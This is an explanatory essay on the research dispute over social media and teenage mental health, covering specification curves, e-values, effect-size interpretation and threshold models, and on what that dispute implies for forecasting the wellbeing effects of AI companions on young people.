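# What the dispute over social media and teenage wellbeing can tell forecasters about AI companions

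## The dispute over social media and the question about AI companions

Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have argued over whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. Smartphones and platforms such as Instagram and Snapchat spread among teenagers in the early 2010s, and within a few years researchers in many Western countries were recording more depression, self-harm and loneliness in that age group. Some think the platforms caused much of the increase, while others, often working from the same datasets, think the evidence for that is weak.

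A similar question has now come up about AI companions, which are conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, emotional support, romance or confiding. The first year-long studies and randomised trials of them appeared only in 2025 and 2026, so forecasters have little direct evidence of how AI companions will affect young people and have to draw on older cases. Social media is the obvious one, and researchers have argued for ten years about how to study its effects.

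### What happened to teenage mental health

Every two years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks a national sample of high school students whether, in the past year, they felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks that they stopped their usual activities. In 2013, 30% said yes, and CDC's *YRBS 2023 Data Summary Trend Report* gives figures of 42% for 2021 and 40% for 2023. The increase was larger among girls, from 39% in 2013 to 53% in 2023, than among boys, from 21% to 28%. The share of all students who had seriously considered suicide rose from 17% to 20% over the same ten years.

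People usually date the decline to "after 2012", which is only approximate. In CDC's series, the overall figure stayed at 30% or 31% through 2017, then jumped to 37% in 2019, before the pandemic. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that teen suicide deaths started rising earlier, around 2008. Because the start date depends on the measure, people arguing for or against a link to a technology have some freedom to choose a measure that supports their case.

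Other countries saw declines too. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social Media Is Harming Young People*, cite PISA, the international survey of fifteen-year-olds at school. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. But in the Gallup World Poll, where people rate their lives on an imaginary ladder, the clearer declines are in English-speaking and Western European countries. Results elsewhere are mixed, as Haidt and Rausch acknowledge in a footnote.

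The American numbers have improved since 2021. In a separate national survey, the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026) found that 15.1% of 12- to 17-year-olds had a major depressive episode in the year to 2025. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* gives the 2021 figure as 21%, but also reports a slight rise in suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts among teenagers between 2024 and 2025. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) shows that persistent sadness fell between 2023 and 2025 but stayed above its 2015 level. Because 2021 was a pandemic year, comparisons that start there make the improvement look larger. Chatbots reached teenagers while these numbers were improving, so someone who reasoned from trends alone would have to give chatbots some of the credit. That is a bad argument, and people often use the same kind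 of reasoning against social media.

### Who blames social media, and who doubts it

Felton uses the nonstandard label "social media hypothesis" for the claim that widespread use of social media was a major contributor to the decline. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued for it in a 2017 book. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, brought it to a much larger public in 2024 with *The Anxious Generation*. Zachary Rausch is Haidt's colleague and co-author.

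At its strongest, their case goes roughly like this. Within a few years, teenagers moved much of their social life onto platforms they could use on their phones. Mental health got worse soon afterwards in many countries at about the same time, which makes a purely national cause unlikely. Heavy users today are more depressed than light users, especially among girls, and people who cut down their use in experiments tend to become less depressed. Haidt and Rausch also point to what they call direct harms, such as cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), which millions of teenagers suffer and which can be traced to a platform without statistical analysis. Haidt also blames overprotection and the loss of free play for the decline in mental health.

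Haidt and Rausch call Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, their most vocal critic. In *The great rewiring, unplugged*, a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, Odgers (2024) wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found no associations, small ones or mixed ones. Amy Orben, at Cambridge, and Andrew Przybylski, at Oxford, did much of the research behind that view. Przybylski and a colleague compared the spread of social media with wellbeing across 72 countries and found no consistent link. He and Orben also worked on an analysis of the largest long-term study of adolescent brain development in the United States, which found no drastic changes associated with digital technology.

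The sceptics argue that if social media were the main cause, the effects should be much bigger than this, so something else must account for most of the decline. Odgers's candidates include the long aftermath of the 2008 recession for the poorest families, the opioid crisis, school shootings and discrimination. Most of these are American problems, which is a weakness given the PISA figures, though the recession was international.

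### Reading the numbers

A correlation measures how closely two things, such as height and shoe size, go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other accounts for statistically. Orben and Przybylski's best-known result comes from a 2019 study that analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in thousands of different ways. It found that digital technology use accounted for 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Eating potatoes accounted for about as much, a comparison that the technology newsletter Platformer repeats in *What a big study of teens says about social media*. The square root of 0.4%, or 0.004, is about 0.06, so the correlation was about −0.06 (negative because more use went with lower wellbeing). With a correlation this small, knowing how much time a teenager spends on screens barely improves a guess at how they feel.

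Even a large correlation doesn't establish the cause. Suppose that teenagers who talk to an AI companion every night are lonelier than those who don't. The companion may have made them lonely, or they may have downloaded it because they were already lonely, which is reverse causation. Or their families may have just moved to a new town, which separated them from their friends and left them with empty evenings to fill. This is confounding, where a third factor causes both the loneliness and the use of the companion. Haidt and Rausch grant that both problems affect simple comparisons of heavy and light social media users, and they give neglectful parenting as an example of a confounder. Odgers goes further and thinks that studies over time mostly point to reverse causation, with troubled adolescents using the platforms more, or differently. Reverse causation is probably a greater concern with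 AI companions, since companies market some of them to people who want company.

Experimenters usually give their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If teenagers average 10 points on a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5, and their scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them score between 5 and 15. An experiment that lowers the average by one point then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about eight in every hundred of their peers.

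### Product safety and historical trends

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often conflate. The product safety question is whether social media is safe for an adolescent who uses it in the ordinary way. They count it as safe if ordinary use neither substantially raises the user's risk of mental health problems nor regularly exposes them to serious direct harm. Ordinary use is heavy, since the average American teenager spends nearly five hours a day on these platforms, including YouTube. The historical trends question is whether the mass adoption of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression, anxiety and self-harm that followed. They conclude that social media is unsafe and was a substantial cause of the rise.

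A person can accept one of those conclusions without the other. SAMHSA's figures imply that there are about 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. If a product caused depression in one in every hundred of them, all of whom would otherwise have avoided it, it would harm about 250,000 people, and no regulator would approve a toy with that record. But the product would add only one percentage point to the national rate. If the rate had risen by ten points, the other nine would still need explaining.

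A similar split has already appeared in public. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the US Senate in 2024 that a National Academies of Sciences report did not support the claim that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level. Haidt and Rausch reply that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individuals. These descriptions of the report can both be accurate. Odgers sees no evidence that social media is driving an epidemic of mental illness, but also wants considerable reforms to the platforms because young people spend so much time on them.

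The opposite combination is odder but possible. Suppose that a girl's classmates arrange everything on Snapchat. Quitting alone would cost her their company, so for her the app may look harmless or even good, while the whole class might have been happier if none of them had ever joined. Felton builds his paper around this gap. Most experimenters take one person off social media and leave the friends on it, and he argues that small effects in such experiments are therefore little evidence against the social media hypothesis. (He doesn't endorse the hypothesis wholesale, and thinks economic causes plausible too.)

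Haidt and Rausch connect their two questions by arguing that harm to millions of adolescents every year could move national rates, so the answer about safety supports the answer about history. The step is reasonable, but it needs more support than they have at that point. The historical question is about a change, and a high level of harm today doesn't show that harm has grown. Cyberbullying, for example, is common, but in CDC's surveys the share of high school students who had experienced it in the past year rose only from 15% in 2013 to 16% in 2023. It is hard to see how that increase could account for much of the ten-point rise in persistent sadness over the same decade, though any growth in cyberbullying before 2013 might have had a larger effect.

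The two camps still treat evidence on one question as an answer to another. Platformer made this complaint in January 2026, after a British study found no effect of time spent on social media on teenagers' emotional difficulties a year later. Critics of social media bans took the result as a vindication, though the researchers had tested a much narrower claim than whether the platforms are safe.

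### What counts as an AI companion

The term "AI companion" describes a way of using software, and people use two main kinds of software this way. The first is dedicated apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which people generally use for company or role-play. Character.AI users talk with characters, many of them invented by other users, while each Replika user has their own companion to name and customise. The second is general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers offer for work, study and everything else. A student is using ChatGPT as an AI companion when she talks through a break-up with it, but not when she asks it to check a chemistry answer.

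AI companions are hard to study because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Counting downloads of dedicated companion apps misses those conversations, while counting all chatbot use includes homework help, which is one reason estimates of how many people use AI companions differ so much. Findings about users of dedicated apps may also not hold for people who confide in general-purpose chatbots, or the reverse, because someone who installs Replika was looking for a companion, whereas someone who confides in ChatGPT may have started using it for homework.

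AI companions also overlap somewhat with social media. Haidt and Rausch define social media by its user profiles, user-generated content, networking, interactivity and, in most cases, a feed selected by an algorithm. A private conversation with a chatbot lacks most of these features and, most importantly, has no audience of classmates. But Character.AI's users publish characters for one another, and Meta, which owns Instagram, has its own chatbot companions.

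### What a forecaster would want to know

Haidt and Rausch's two questions can also be asked about the future effects of AI companions. The first is how much more or less lonely or depressed a typical adolescent user would be after a year without an AI companion, if everyone around them carried on as before. The second is how different rates of loneliness and depression across the whole age group would be in, say, 2035 if AI companions had never spread among adolescents.

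The effect of one person using a companion could even be the opposite of the effect of many people using them. A companion might comfort a shy boy, but if many of his schoolmates confide in companions over a school year, he might have fewer people to talk to. Felton names widespread access to generative AI as a case where researchers may need to randomise whole groups, because trials on single users would miss such effects.

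Forecasting an effect is also harder than forecasting a rate. Forecasters can predict SAMHSA's next figure for teenage depression and check it within a couple of years. The effect of AI companions on that figure is the difference between the actual rate and what the rate would have been without them, which no survey can measure directly. If the rate rises from 15% to 18% by 2032, companions may have caused the increase, or they may have kept the rate from reaching 19%.

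With so little direct evidence, forecasters fall back on a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to predict the new one. For example, a couple planning a new kitchen can add up the time for each job, or they can ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and they usually give the better forecast.

It is much less clear what AI companions should be compared with, so the choice of comparison is the first of three lessons that the social media dispute may hold. Haidt and Rausch reject the comparison between worries about social media and the 1950s panic over comic books. Platformer compares the platforms to casinos, which exclude 13-year-olds without waiting for longitudinal studies. Before looking at any study of companions, a forecaster who starts from comic books will expect the alarm over them to fade, while one who starts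 from casinos will expect lasting harm to a minority.

The second possible lesson is about interpreting effect sizes. Researchers have disagreed over whether the same small average effects show that social media is harmful, partly because few people said beforehand how large an effect would have to be, and in whom, to count as serious. Forecasters could still set that threshold for AI companions before most of the results come in.

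The last is about acting on late evidence. A child who was ten in 2012 turned twenty-four in 2026, and the historical trends question was still in dispute. Haidt and Rausch think governments should act once harm is more likely than not, as a civil court would. Waiting for official bodies to agree may not help much. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

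## Large surveys analysed in thousands of ways

Researchers who wanted to know whether screens made teenagers unhappy mostly started with existing surveys. Government agencies and universities run large ones every few years, with questions on topics from breakfast to drug use, and anyone with access to the answers can look for a correlation. The problem is that there are so many ways to do this. An analyst can count hours on social media or on all screens, and can measure wellbeing with a single question about hopelessness or an average of thirteen questions.

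Orben describes the problem in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter that gives a full version of the 2019 study she published with Przybylski. With tens of thousands of respondents, even a correlation below 0.01 can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large. An analyst who tries enough ways of analysing the data will therefore nearly always find something to publish, and readers see only the analysis that was picked.

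### How a specification curve works

Specification curve analysis shows the results of all the combinations at once. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who introduced it in 2015, tried it on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They counted 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the same storms. Most gave an effect in the same direction as the paper's, but few of the results were statistically significant, and the whole set looked much like what they would have got if names made no difference.

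The analyst begins by listing every choice that a competent person could defend. For the CDC's survey of high school students, Orben's list came to 372 combinations. An analyst can use the survey's five questions on hopelessness and suicide singly or average any group of them, which gives 31 measures of wellbeing. There were three measures of technology use (television, electronic devices, or the mean of the two) and two ways of scoring the wellbeing answers. The analyst could also include or leave out control variables, which are other facts about each teenager, such as ethnicity, that the analysis holds constant. Multiplying 31 by 3, 2 and 2 gives 372.

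The analyst then runs all 372 analyses. Each produces a standardised coefficient, β, which is the difference in wellbeing, in standard deviations, between teenagers who are one standard deviation apart in technology use. Without controls, β equals the correlation. To make the curve, the analyst plots the estimates in order from most negative to most positive, with a grid underneath showing the choices behind each one. The headline result is usually the median, or middle estimate.

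The last step tests whether chance could have produced the curve. This is harder than testing a single result because the 372 analyses use the same teenagers, so they aren't independent. Orben therefore made artificial data in which technology had no association with wellbeing, by subtracting β times each teenager's technology use from their wellbeing score. She then drew teenagers at random from the altered data, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and recalculated the whole curve. She did this 500 times. If hardly any of the 500 artificial curves have a median as large as the real curve's, chance is a poor explanation.

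### What Orben and Przybylski found

Their 355,358 adolescents came from three surveys between 2007 and 2016. About 75,000 were from the CDC's survey, about 269,000 from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of American pupils, and about 12,000 from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000. The Monitoring the Future data could be analysed in 40,966 defensible ways and the British data in 603,979,752. Orben ran 20,004 of the British analyses. The table gives the median β for all the analyses of each survey and for some subsets.

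| Analyses included | CDC survey | Monitoring the Future | Millennium Cohort Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.035 | −0.005 | −0.032 |
| Social media only | no separate question | −0.031 | −0.056 |
| Weekday television only | −0.012 | 0.002 | −0.043 |
| Without controls | −0.035 | −0.013 | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.034 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Teenagers' own reports of wellbeing | – | – | −0.046 |
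| Parents' reports of wellbeing | – | – | about 0 |

All three overall medians are negative and close to zero. In each survey, none of the 500 artificial curves had a median as large as the real one, so the association almost certainly exists, but it is very small. The well-known figure of "at most 0.4%" is the median share of variation explained in the British study, the highest of the three. Some subsets had higher medians, including 0.9% for British teenagers' social media use alone.

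Orben and Przybylski concluded that the effects were too small to warrant a change in policy, which *Improving Transparency* softens to "probably too small". The specification curve alone can't establish whether they are too small, because that also depends on what the policy would cost and whether a small average may hide larger effects on some teenagers.

Orben also checked where Twenge's 2017 analysis of Monitoring the Future would fall on the curve. Its estimate for social media was at the 12th percentile, more negative than about 88% of the alternatives. Twenge's choices were defensible, but they gave one of the stronger results available.

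### Which choices moved the result

Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in the same journal in 2020, arguing that Orben and Przybylski had underestimated the harm. Twenge and Haidt, with other co-authors, then re-ran the curves in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health* (2022). They reproduced the original results with the original settings, then changed four of those settings. They analysed social media separately from television and other screens, analysed girls separately from boys, removed some of the controls, and gave each wellbeing questionnaire equal weight so that one with many subscales couldn't dominate. Among girls, the median β for social media was now between −0.11 and −0.24. Squaring those values gives roughly 1% to 6% of the variation in mental health.

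Orben's subsets give some idea of how much each change matters. Looking only at social media moves the median from −0.005 to −0.031 in Monitoring the Future and from −0.032 to −0.056 in the British study. This restriction is hard to object to, because television is not part of the social media hypothesis and averaging it in with Instagram dilutes any effect of Instagram. Splitting girls from boys is also reasonable, because depression had risen more among girls. But there are many ways to split a sample, and an analyst who tries them all and keeps the strongest result is doing what specification curves were meant to prevent.

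The controls are a harder problem. In the British study they take the median from −0.068 almost to zero. They include family income and the mother's psychological distress, and also how close the teenager feels to their parents and how much they dislike school. Suppose that a girl from an unhappy home spends her evenings online to get away from it. Closeness to parents is then a confounder, and leaving it out makes social media look worse than it is. Now suppose that she quarrels with her parents about her phone, and the quarrels make her miserable. In that case closeness to parents is a mediator, a step on the way from the cause to the effect, and controlling for it removes part of the harm that the study is looking for. Both things probably happen, and the survey has the same column of answers for both. (The controls also change who is in the analysis. About 40% of the British teenagers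 drop out because an answer is missing somewhere, so some of the fall may come from comparing different people.)

The result also depends on who reports the teenager's wellbeing. When British parents answered those questions, the association disappeared. Orben suspects that the link in the teenagers' answers comes partly from the same person reporting both screen time and wellbeing, since a gloomy fourteen-year-old might overestimate her screen time and underrate her life. But parents don't always notice that a child is depressed.

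Taking the median of all these analyses weights each one equally, which is also a choice. The British parents answered 25 questions and the teenagers 24. One more question doubles the number of possible averages, so two thirds of the 604 million analyses would use the parents' answers, only because their questionnaire was one question longer. The 20,004 analyses that Orben ran were split about evenly between the two. That is more sensible, but someone who trusts teenagers to know how they feel would want to give the parents' answers less weight.

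### Testing each pair separately

Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, advise against using a single median in cases like this one. (Multiverse analysis is closely related to specification curve analysis.) One of their objections is that a median near zero can hide a large association for one technology behind small ones for the rest. Another is that estimates with and without controls measure different things. For example, a number halfway between the pay gap for all men and women and the gap for men and women in the same job measures neither gap.

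A reanalysis of the British study tested five kinds of technology against eight outcomes, always with the same 14 controls. That makes 40 tests, of which about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if technology had nothing to do with wellbeing. To deal with this, the reanalysis uses e-values, a measure of evidence that would average 1 or less if there were no association. An e-value is like the payout from a £1 bet that has no expected profit unless the association is real. If there were no association, the bet would pay £20 or more at most one time in twenty.

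Running 40 bets at once calls for a stricter threshold. To keep the expected share of false findings at 5% or less, analysts can rank the e-values from largest to smallest and multiply each by its rank. The findings are all the results down to the last rank where the product is at least 800, which is 40 divided by 0.05. The fourth-largest e-value was 396, which gives a product of 1,584. The fifth was about 53, which gives only about 263. Rognon-Vael and Rossell use a refined version of the rule and get the same four findings. Internet use went with low self-esteem, depressive symptoms and problems with peers, and social media use went with depressive symptoms.

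The heaviest social media users, those on it for seven hours or more on a weekday, had about 3 times the odds of depressive symptoms that non-users had. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 1.4 to 6.7. If 10% of non-users had depressive symptoms, tripled odds would mean that 25% of the heaviest users did.

Rognon-Vael and Rossell call this the opposite of what Orben and Przybylski concluded, but the two results are closer than that. Orben's test had already found an association beyond chance, and comparing no use with seven hours a day gives a larger number than comparing teenagers one standard deviation apart. The new analysis does weaken the sceptical argument that family circumstances explain almost all of the association. Orben's median with controls suggested this because it was nearly zero, but it also included television and parents' reports. For social media and teenagers'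 own reports of depression, the association remains after controlling for closeness to parents and 13 other variables.

E-values could also be useful for studying AI companions, where surveys are arriving one at a time. Researchers can multiply e-values from independent surveys, and can decide whether to run another after seeing the last one, without invalidating the test. Multiplying the British e-value for social media and depression by the one from Monitoring the Future gives about 2 × 10¹⁶, which is overwhelming evidence of an association in at least one of the two countries. Rognon-Vael and Rossell don't claim that the association is causal.

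Running more analyses does not remove confounding, because every analysis draws on the same survey answers. If nobody asked the teenagers whether their parents were divorcing, none of the 20,004 analyses can adjust for it. All of them may then be wrong in the same direction, and they may agree closely enough to look reassuring. More analyses also can't rule out reverse causation, in which sad teenagers go online more, when a survey asks about screens and sadness on the same day. Orben's artificial data can't rule it out either, because they show what the results would look like if use and wellbeing were unrelated, and reverse causation would make them related.

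### Surveys of people who use AI companions

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The participants came from Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. They had used Character.AI for over a month and talked with at least three characters. They rated six statements about their lives, such as "I am satisfied with my life" and "I feel lonely", on a seven-point scale. A smaller group of 237 also shared chat logs.

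The researchers identified companion use in three ways, which gave very different counts. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who shared chat logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

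Companion use was associated with lower wellbeing by all three measures. People whose main reason for using Character.AI was companionship scored 0.48 lower than the others, and people who described a companion in their own words scored 0.32 lower. But more intensive use of Character.AI in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the full sample, by 0.27 to 0.29 for each unit of intensity. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that heavy users were happier or that people who used the app for company were less happy.

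The choice of controls matters here too. The gap of −0.48 is between people who use the app with equal intensity. More intense use went with higher wellbeing, so holding intensity constant may make the companionship group look worse. When Zhang and colleagues left intensity out and controlled for the number of close friends and relatives, the gap shrank to −0.22, and the gap based on people's own descriptions shrank from −0.32 to −0.14. The number of friends, like closeness to parents, could be a confounder or a mediator.

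The paper labels its coefficients as standardised, but its models have a baseline of about 4.6, which makes sense only if wellbeing was left on its seven-point scale. The coefficients therefore need converting before they can be compared with those for social media. A rough conversion, using the spread of wellbeing scores and the size of each group, gives a β of about −0.12 for both −0.48 and −0.32, and about −0.05 for both −0.22 and −0.14. So the association for adult companion users is about as large as the associations that psychologists dispute for teenagers and social media, and just as sensitive to the choice of controls.

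Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among more intensive users. Stanford (2026), in an article about the study, warns of a vicious circle in which people with few friends are drawn into intense companion use, which then cuts their real-world contact further. That may happen, but the study's coefficients don't show intensive companion users doing worse than light ones. Among participants who used chatbots mainly for other reasons, each unit of intensity went with wellbeing 0.30 higher. For the companionship group, the figure was 0.30 minus 0.31, or about zero. The gap was wider among intensive users because heavier use went with higher wellbeing in everyone else but not in the companionship group. The pattern also vanished when the researchers switched to people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot. Confiding looks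 more worrying, because people in the companionship group who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things had lower wellbeing. This result too was clear only for the main-reason measure, which rests on about 133 people.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish causes. It includes no non-users, so even a perfect analysis would only compare people who use Character.AI for company with people who use it for something else. It also leaves out anyone who gave up the app within a month and everyone under 18. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), people with lower wellbeing were more likely to share their chat logs. The researchers corrected for differences in age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, but not in wellbeing.

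Gallup's survey of November 2026 does include teenagers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The title of Gallup's page, *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, also names a social media company. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Some of that advice must have been about break-ups and rows with friends, so the share who had confided in a chatbot is probably between those two figures.

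Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, and Gallup's researchers say they can't tell which came first. Elsewhere in the survey, six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, which suggests that loneliness leads to scrolling. Some people probably use chatbots the same way. Nearly half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, so a single figure for all 16 countries may hide as much variation as Orben's average over all screens did.

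### Seventy-two ways to study AI companions

Imagine that a research team has a good survey of teenagers and wants to know how AI companions relate to wellbeing. It could define companion use in four ways:

- having an account on a dedicated app such as Replika
- giving companionship as the main reason for using any chatbot
- describing a chatbot as a friend or partner
- confiding in any chatbot at least once a week

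It has three outcomes (loneliness, depressive symptoms and life satisfaction), all scored so that higher is better. It also has three sets of controls. The first is empty, the second has age, gender and family income, and the third adds how lonely each teenager was before they started using a companion. It can study all teenagers or only those who use chatbots. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 specifications.

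Adjusting for earlier loneliness is the choice most likely to reverse the sign of the result. Suppose companions raise wellbeing by 0.10 standard deviations, earlier loneliness lowers it by 0.50, and the correlation between earlier loneliness and companion use is 0.40 because lonely teenagers seek companions out. An analysis that ignores earlier loneliness will then find an effect of 0.10 − (0.50 × 0.40) = −0.10, making a mildly helpful product look mildly harmful. These numbers are invented, but they aren't extreme.

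It matters when a survey measures loneliness, because if companions make teenagers lonelier, adjusting for their current loneliness would hide that harm. A survey conducted only once can measure just current loneliness or people's memories of how they used to feel. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, which is a start, but they were already using the app at the time of the first survey.

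The choice of population could also change the answer. A survey of chatbot users compares teenagers who confide in ChatGPT with those who use it for tasks such as chemistry homework. A survey of all teenagers also compares them with those whose parents don't allow chatbots and those who have no interest in them, who may be happier or unhappier for reasons no one measured.

Suppose the 24 specifications that include earlier loneliness give estimates near +0.10 and the other 48 give estimates near −0.10. The median is then about −0.10, and the team could report that two thirds of its analyses point to harm, even though only the other third control for the most obvious confounder. If the team had instead used four loneliness questionnaires and treated each as a separate set of controls, 96 of 144 specifications would be near +0.10, and the median would change sign with no new data.

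A forecasting question about "the association between AI companions and teenage wellbeing" could therefore resolve either way on the same data. It would be better to pick in advance one of the 72 that adjusts for earlier loneliness.

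## What a small average effect can mean

Researchers can agree on a correlation and still disagree about whether it is worrying. In the CDC's survey of high school students, the correlation between using electronic devices and attempting suicide is 0.06. In *Six Facts About Screens and Teen Mental Health*, Twenge also reports from the same data that 12% of students who used devices for five or more hours a day had attempted suicide, compared with 6% of those who used them for one hour. Most people would be alarmed by that difference, even if they found a correlation of 0.06 trivial.

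Both numbers are accurate, but neither shows that devices caused the suicide attempts. The correlation is small because even among heavy users, 88% had not attempted suicide. Twenge thinks the disagreement is partly between fields. She writes in *But aren't the links between social media use and depression small* that psychologists often dismiss correlations of 0.10 or 0.20, while researchers in medicine and public health are more likely to compare rates of depression.

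### Converting between measures

Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% of variation explained corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The median β in the same British data was −0.032, which squares to only 0.1%. The two medians differ partly because positive and negative estimates cancel out in β but not in its square. For parents' reports of wellbeing, for example, *Improving Transparency* gives a median β of about zero but a median of 0.3% of variation explained.

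The share of variation explained is a poor guide to harm. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) shows why with a game in which a player flips a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings is also twice as large (0.89 against 0.45). But the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is 80% for the dime and 20% for the nickel, so the dime appears to matter four times as much.

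Correlations can also be tiny when the outcome is rare. Twenge gives the example of the original Salk polio vaccine trials. Unvaccinated children were more than three times as likely to catch polio, but the correlation between vaccination and catching it was only 0.01. So few children in either group fell ill that knowing whether a child was vaccinated hardly helped to predict whether that child would.

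Dividing a correlation by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people in one of two groups, gives the gap between the groups in standard deviations. If half of all teenagers use a product, a correlation of 0.06 means that users and non-users differ by 0.12 standard deviations. If only one in ten uses it, the same correlation means a gap of 0.20. In the survey of adult Character.AI users, two ways of identifying companion users both gave a β of about −0.12, but this implies a different gap for each. The 11.8% who mainly wanted companionship were about 0.37 standard deviations below everyone else, while the 51% who described a companion in their own words were only about 0.24 below.

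### Moving people over a threshold

Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve and 10% of teenagers are above the threshold for a clinical problem. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If something makes every teenager's score 0.05 standard deviations worse, the threshold is only 1.23 standard deviations above the new average, and 10.9% of teenagers are above it. A shift of 0.2 raises the share to 14%. Among 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17, the smaller shift would put about 230,000 more teenagers above the threshold, and the larger one about a million.

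*Small correlations can drive large increases in teen depression* (Said, 2022) uses a threshold model to defend the social media hypothesis. Said puts the correlation between social media use and wellbeing at −0.17 for girls, and notes that major depressive episodes among girls had risen by 52% since 2005. A rough calculation shows how a correlation that small could produce a rise that large. If 10% of girls were above the threshold for depression before social media, and average use is now 1.5 standard deviations above no use at all, the shift is about 0.26 standard deviations (1.5 × 0.17), which raises the share from 10% to 15.2%.

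The result is so large because a correlation compares girls with one another, while the historical change took nearly all of them from no use to some. If every girl spent five hours a day on social media, a survey could find no correlation, however much harm those hours did. Twenge's 2017 paper reported a correlation of 0.06 between social media use and girls' depressive symptoms. In a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog (Gelman, 2018), the writer pointed out that the correlation fell to 0.03 once the trend over time was removed. But if social media caused the trend, removing it removes part of the effect, while leaving it in means blaming social media for everything else that changed between 2009 and 2015.

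Several assumptions behind these calculations could be wrong, most importantly that the whole correlation is causal. If half of Said's 0.17 comes from confounding or reverse causation, depression rises by about 24% instead of 52%. The calculations also depend on how many people are just below the threshold, and real depression scores often bunch at the low end instead of following a bell curve. They shift every teenager's score, including the scores of those who never use the product, and they ignore any effect that users have on one another, which can be large. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed Americans which friends had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

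The figure of 230,000 extra cases is also easy to misread. If everyone shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, each new case was already very close to the threshold and got only that much worse, so nobody went from well to seriously ill.

### One average, several patterns of harm

An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that every user is slightly worse off, or that 5% of users are a full standard deviation worse off and the rest are unaffected. The table uses the same 10% threshold and assumes that all 25 million teenagers are users.

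| Who is affected, and by how much | Average harm (SD) | Share above threshold | Extra teenagers above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 0.05 SD worse | 0.05 | 10.9% | 230,000 |
| Everyone, 0.2 SD worse | 0.20 | 14.0% | 1 million |
| A random 5%, 1 SD worse | 0.05 | 11.4% | 360,000 |
| 5% who were already above the threshold, 1 SD worse | 0.05 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 5% who were less than 1 SD below it, 1 SD worse | 0.05 | 15.0% | 1.25 million |
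| 5%, 0.95 SD worse; everyone else 0.05 SD better | 0 | 10.5% | 140,000 |

Four of these rows have the same average effect, but the number of extra teenagers above the threshold ranges from none to 1.25 million. The row with no extra teenagers above it may be the worst of the four, because all the harm falls on teenagers who were already ill.

Some of these patterns would be hard to tell apart by experiment. An experimenter needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If the harm falls on a random 5% of people, it also widens the spread of scores by about 2%, but detecting that takes about 14,600 people in each group. Most researchers therefore report an average and perhaps a few subgroups. In one trial, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by an average of 0.060 standard deviations, and those who left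 Instagram improved by 0.041. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little* treats these averages as the sign of "a very modest annoyance". But an exploratory analysis in the trial suggested that the Instagram effect came from women under 25.

Averaging over outcomes can also hide larger correlations for particular outcomes. Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* gives an overall effect of 0.01 from a meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock of Stanford. Haidt points out in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* that in the version Hancock's team posted in 2022, which covered 226 studies, the correlation was 0.12 for depression and 0.13 for anxiety.

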